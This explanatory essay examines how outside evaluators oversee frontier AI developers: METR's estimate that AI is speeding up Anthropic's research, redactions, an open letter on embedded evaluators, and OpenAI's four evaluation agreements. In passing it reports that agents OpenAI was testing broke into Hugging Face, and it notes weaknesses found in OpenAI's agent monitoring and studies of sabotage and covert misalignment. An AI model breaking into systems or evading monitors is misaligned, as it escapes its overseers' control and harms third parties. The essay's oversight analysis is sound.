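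The main published evidence is an index that Anthropic uses to summarise its models' scores on many tests. METR estimates that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model had put the figure at 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The three models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Anyone who looked only at released models could reasonably have argued that the pace had hardly changed.

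The index may exaggerate real progress, because its tasks have answers that are easy to check. The comparison may also overstate the acceleration if Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. But METR thought it might be underestimating the acceleration, since some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

The informal internal surveys gave much higher numbers. Staff who used the newest model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered without much thought, and because employees writing code 12 times as fast does not make a company move 12 times as fast.

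METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the increase to the use of AI in research, but with a lot of uncertainty.

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the public version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and tell readers that these depended on missing evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what had been removed.

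METR admitted that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for questions this serious. Readers cannot redo METR's analysis themselves, though they are better off than the Venezuelans whose electoral council withheld the tally sheets, because an outside group has at least seen the figures.

Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. Somebody who saw all of it might be less certain than a reader of the public version.

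Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the redactions on grounds of commercial secrecy and safety. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, he added that METR had complete independence to reach its conclusions and that he shared many of them. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including how the company measured up to its safety policy.

Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press report carried by KSL. Its interest in METR's verdict was therefore mixed, since the news that its models were improving twice as fast might please investors but alarm regulators. The company doesn't seem to have pushed the conclusion in either direction, but it decided how much of the evidence investors and regulators could see.

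### Twice as fast as what?

Anthropic's own estimate seemed lower than METR's. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed.

The two statements measure different things. METR compared Anthropic's present pace with its past pace, whatever had caused the change. Anthropic compared its present pace with the pace it would have today if its researchers had no AI to help them. Let $a$ be the present pace as a multiple of the old one, and let $h$ be the share of the increase that comes from AI. Without AI, the present pace would be $1+(1-h)(a-1)$, so the speed-up due to AI is

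$$\frac{a}{1+(1-h)(a-1)}$$

With METR's figures of 1.9 for the index and 80 per cent for AI's share, this gives

$$\frac{1.9}{1+0.2\times 0.9} = \frac{1.9}{1.18} \approx 1.6$$

So Anthropic's models could have been improving almost twice as fast as a year earlier even though AI made the work only about 1.6 times as fast. With AI's share at 80 per cent, the overall pace would have to be about 2.7 times the old one for AI alone to account for a doubling. That is near the top of METR's range of 1.3 to 3.

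This calculation probably understates the effect of AI. It assumes that AI contributed nothing to Anthropic's progress before October 2025, although the company's researchers were already using Claude by then. If AI had already made them 10 per cent faster, the speed-up due to AI would now be about 1.7.

The difference in definitions doesn't fully explain the disagreement. METR also read a private version of the August risk report and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL quotes it. Some of the gap may come from timing, since METR's estimate is for October. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the project as her colleagues' work, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

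An outsider would need a more detailed breakdown of the acceleration to decide between them. METR said that Anthropic's redactions limited its ability to give one.

### The promise of employee-level access

On 12 September, while METR was still working on its report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Anthropic pledged to take in embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer for a period, and to give them the same level of access as employees. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

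Six days later more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatories wanted every frontier developer to admit evaluators on at least these terms:

1. The evaluators have full editorial control. AI companies do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them and never make a reward depend on the findings.
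2. Each company admits several organisations with different expertise, and encourages them to report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. The evaluators publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact material only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
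4. The company does not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and the evaluators have funding that would survive a quarrel with it.
5. The evaluators can use the same systems, data and offices as the senior employees who do comparable work, and can talk frankly to staff one to one. The company may still protect sensitive data that belongs to customers and other outsiders.

Some of the signatories, including the chief executive of Transluce and a member of METR's staff, run or work for organisations that would benefit from these terms, though they signed in a personal capacity. Their interest in getting access does not make the conditions unreasonable, but a developer might fairly ask whether every evaluator needs as much access as a senior employee.

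An outside evaluator may need only the model and some records to check whether it behaves badly in one kind of test. Checking whether a company follows its own safety rules requires much more access, because the evidence may be in a chat message or in the memory of an engineer who isn't on the interview list. Employee-level access lets an evaluator follow such leads without asking permission each time and thereby revealing what it has noticed.

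### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI was under pressure when it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In July, agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California had just sued the company, and that the state's attorney general called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

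OpenAI said the evaluators would receive some of the same resources as its own researchers, depending on what each assessment needed. The table combines the terms in ITPro's article with those thezvi quotes from OpenAI and the evaluators. A dash marks a term that neither account specifies. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training.

| Evaluator | Scope | Duration | Access | Redaction | Publication |
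|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice | Four months, with a team of six | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records and researchers | OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports on methods, conclusions and limitations |
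| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its own tests missed | — | Checkpoints and records from that run | — | — |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models after training | Six weeks; both sides intend a further eight or so in early 2027 | Selected released and unreleased models, the tests and their results, safety documents and researchers | — | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
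| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | — | Model internals | — | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but Goodfire will also publish some findings |

The agreements meet some of the Forum's conditions. OpenAI chose several organisations with different skills. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. Apollo can report which questions it could not assess, and OpenAI cannot demand a cut merely because a finding makes the company look bad.

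However, the evaluators do not have employee-level access. They cannot read OpenAI's Slack messages, and the company limits whom they can talk to. None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which Mowshowitz considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, including an analysis of internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had agreed to something "less expansive". A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, will go ahead only if the two agree on its scope.

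OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord, which calls for independent assessments but does not mention employee-level access. Altman's pledge was more specific. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin called the METR agreement extremely narrow but thought the four projects were a reasonable first step. OpenAI also describes this work as a first phase, so it may still do what Altman promised, though the agreements do not commit it to doing so.

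Apollo's right to publish is weaker than it appears. The Forum would allow redactions only to protect critical interests, and only for a limited time, but OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove any confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Most of what an evaluator sees inside a company is confidential. The rule against cutting a finding just because it is unfavourable helps only if somebody can tell why OpenAI wants it cut. The word "request" also leaves it unclear whether Apollo can refuse.

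Transluce's restriction may matter more than Apollo's. Much of the acceleration at Anthropic was visible only in its unreleased models. If the alignment tests at OpenAI work well on its public models but badly on a stronger internal one, Transluce could tell OpenAI but not the public.

Goodfire's main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to a technical collaboration than a review. It may well make the models safer, but it does not provide a fourth independent opinion on whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough.

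### What employees can tell an evaluator

Apollo may publish information from its conversations with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety test to meet a deadline. If OpenAI won't confirm this, Apollo has to find evidence of it in the records it can see, which will be harder without access to Slack. Apollo may tell readers that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

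Such a rule is reasonable because employees can be mistaken or may know only part of a story, and an evaluator that prints office rumours will soon lose the trust of both staff and managers. But the rule also gives the reviewed party control over the evidence it would least like to see published. Readers also learn little from being told that confirmation was declined if Apollo cannot say what the employee had claimed.

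Employees must also be willing to talk to evaluators. That autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The ostensible reason, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, was that they had in some way shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Mowshowitz did not judge whether the dismissals were justified, but thought they could discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators.

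One of the three, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week at the company he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in their access and scope. He asked his colleagues why the auditors were negotiating at all, since Altman had already promised evaluators continued access like that of employees, and nobody had a good answer. All three regard the November agreements as a retreat from that promise and say the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants.

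People who have just lost their jobs may judge their old employer harshly, but anyone can check their criticism of the agreements by comparing the terms with Altman's pledge. The dismissals are harder to assess, because an outsider would have to know exactly what information the three passed on, and to whom. A company can reasonably punish an employee for leaking customers' data or a description of an unfixed security flaw. The dismissals would be much more worrying if the three had shared only what METR needed for its investigation.

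Whatever the truth, other employees have learned that helping an outside review can be risky. In its letter, the Forum asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators, but doesn't mention the employees who talk to them. A written rule on what staff may share with an embedded evaluator would give the company something to enforce and employees who followed it a defence.

### Why companies keep secrets

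AI companies have better reasons for secrecy than a government that hides its tally sheets, because an account of how a company detects misbehaving agents may help somebody get around its defences, a risk that publishing a polling station's total does not carry. In October METR and Redwood Research, another research group, reported finding new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. Publishing full instructions for exploiting those weaknesses before OpenAI could fix them would not make anyone safer.

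Trade secrets are a weaker but real reason. A developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars finding a better way to train models. If admitting an evaluator meant giving that method to rivals, the developer would probably stop admitting evaluators. Privacy matters too, because internal records may contain users' conversations or the names of employees who spoke in confidence.

A company can still show the evidence to people who have a duty to protect it. Mowshowitz reports that the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and he thinks legislators should ask for METR's full report.

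### How a notice of redaction helps

METR has shown how an evaluator can review the redactions themselves. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might sabotage work or act against human wishes. It gave METR the full text as well as the version with redactions, and asked METR to comment publicly on what it planned to remove. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) answered four questions:

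1. How much did the company remove, and what kind of material was it?
2. Are its stated reasons convincing?
3. Do the redactions strike a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's?
4. Does any of the missing material affect the reviewer's disagreements with the report?

Anthropic had removed relatively little, mostly technical details about training and internal research, and had marked each gap in the text. METR thought the redactions reasonable but asked Anthropic to summarise the missing evidence about how far Opus 4 differed from an earlier model, because that evidence affected METR's conclusions. Anthropic then added to the public report that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power.

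Anthropic also saw drafts of METR's review, and here its involvement seems to have done some good. An earlier draft listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final one lists 9 and 3. METR explains that Anthropic dealt with some of the issues by changing its report, and that some of the final issues were new. Without that explanation, the drop could look like an evaluator softening its criticism under pressure. Readers know about the drop only because METR chose to disclose it.

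A notice of redaction is useful even when readers never see the missing text. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an evaluator found a serious problem. If it did, the company removes the finding 80 per cent of the time. If it did not, the company still removes some ordinary trade secrets 20 per cent of the time. Without notices, the reader cannot tell a clean report from a censored one. When a report mentions no problem, the chance that the evaluator found one is

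$$\frac{0.3\times 0.8}{0.3\times 0.8+0.7} \approx 0.26$$

which is hardly lower than before. Now suppose that the evaluator must mark every redaction. A report with no marks and no reported problem means that the evaluator found nothing serious. A report with marks but no reported problem should raise the reader's estimate to

$$\frac{0.3\times 0.8}{0.3\times 0.8+0.7\times 0.2} \approx 0.63$$

The notice therefore makes an uncensored report more reassuring, and gives a company with nothing to hide a reason to redact less. If a company removes material from every report, good or bad, the notice is uninformative and the reader's estimate stays at 30 per cent. In that case the evaluator also needs to explain what kind of evidence the company removed and whether the report's conclusions depend on it.

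METR did this in its November report on Anthropic but not consistently in the four-company report, where it marked only the redactions it considered highly relevant. Readers can learn from the November statement how heavily they are relying on METR, but not whether METR read the evidence correctly.

The Forum's time limit on redactions would eventually let other researchers see the evidence behind METR's estimate. Details of how Anthropic trained a model in 2026 will be worth much less to a rival once both companies have released several newer models. If Anthropic published the evidence then, researchers could check the estimate and decide how far to trust METR's judgement on evidence that is still secret.
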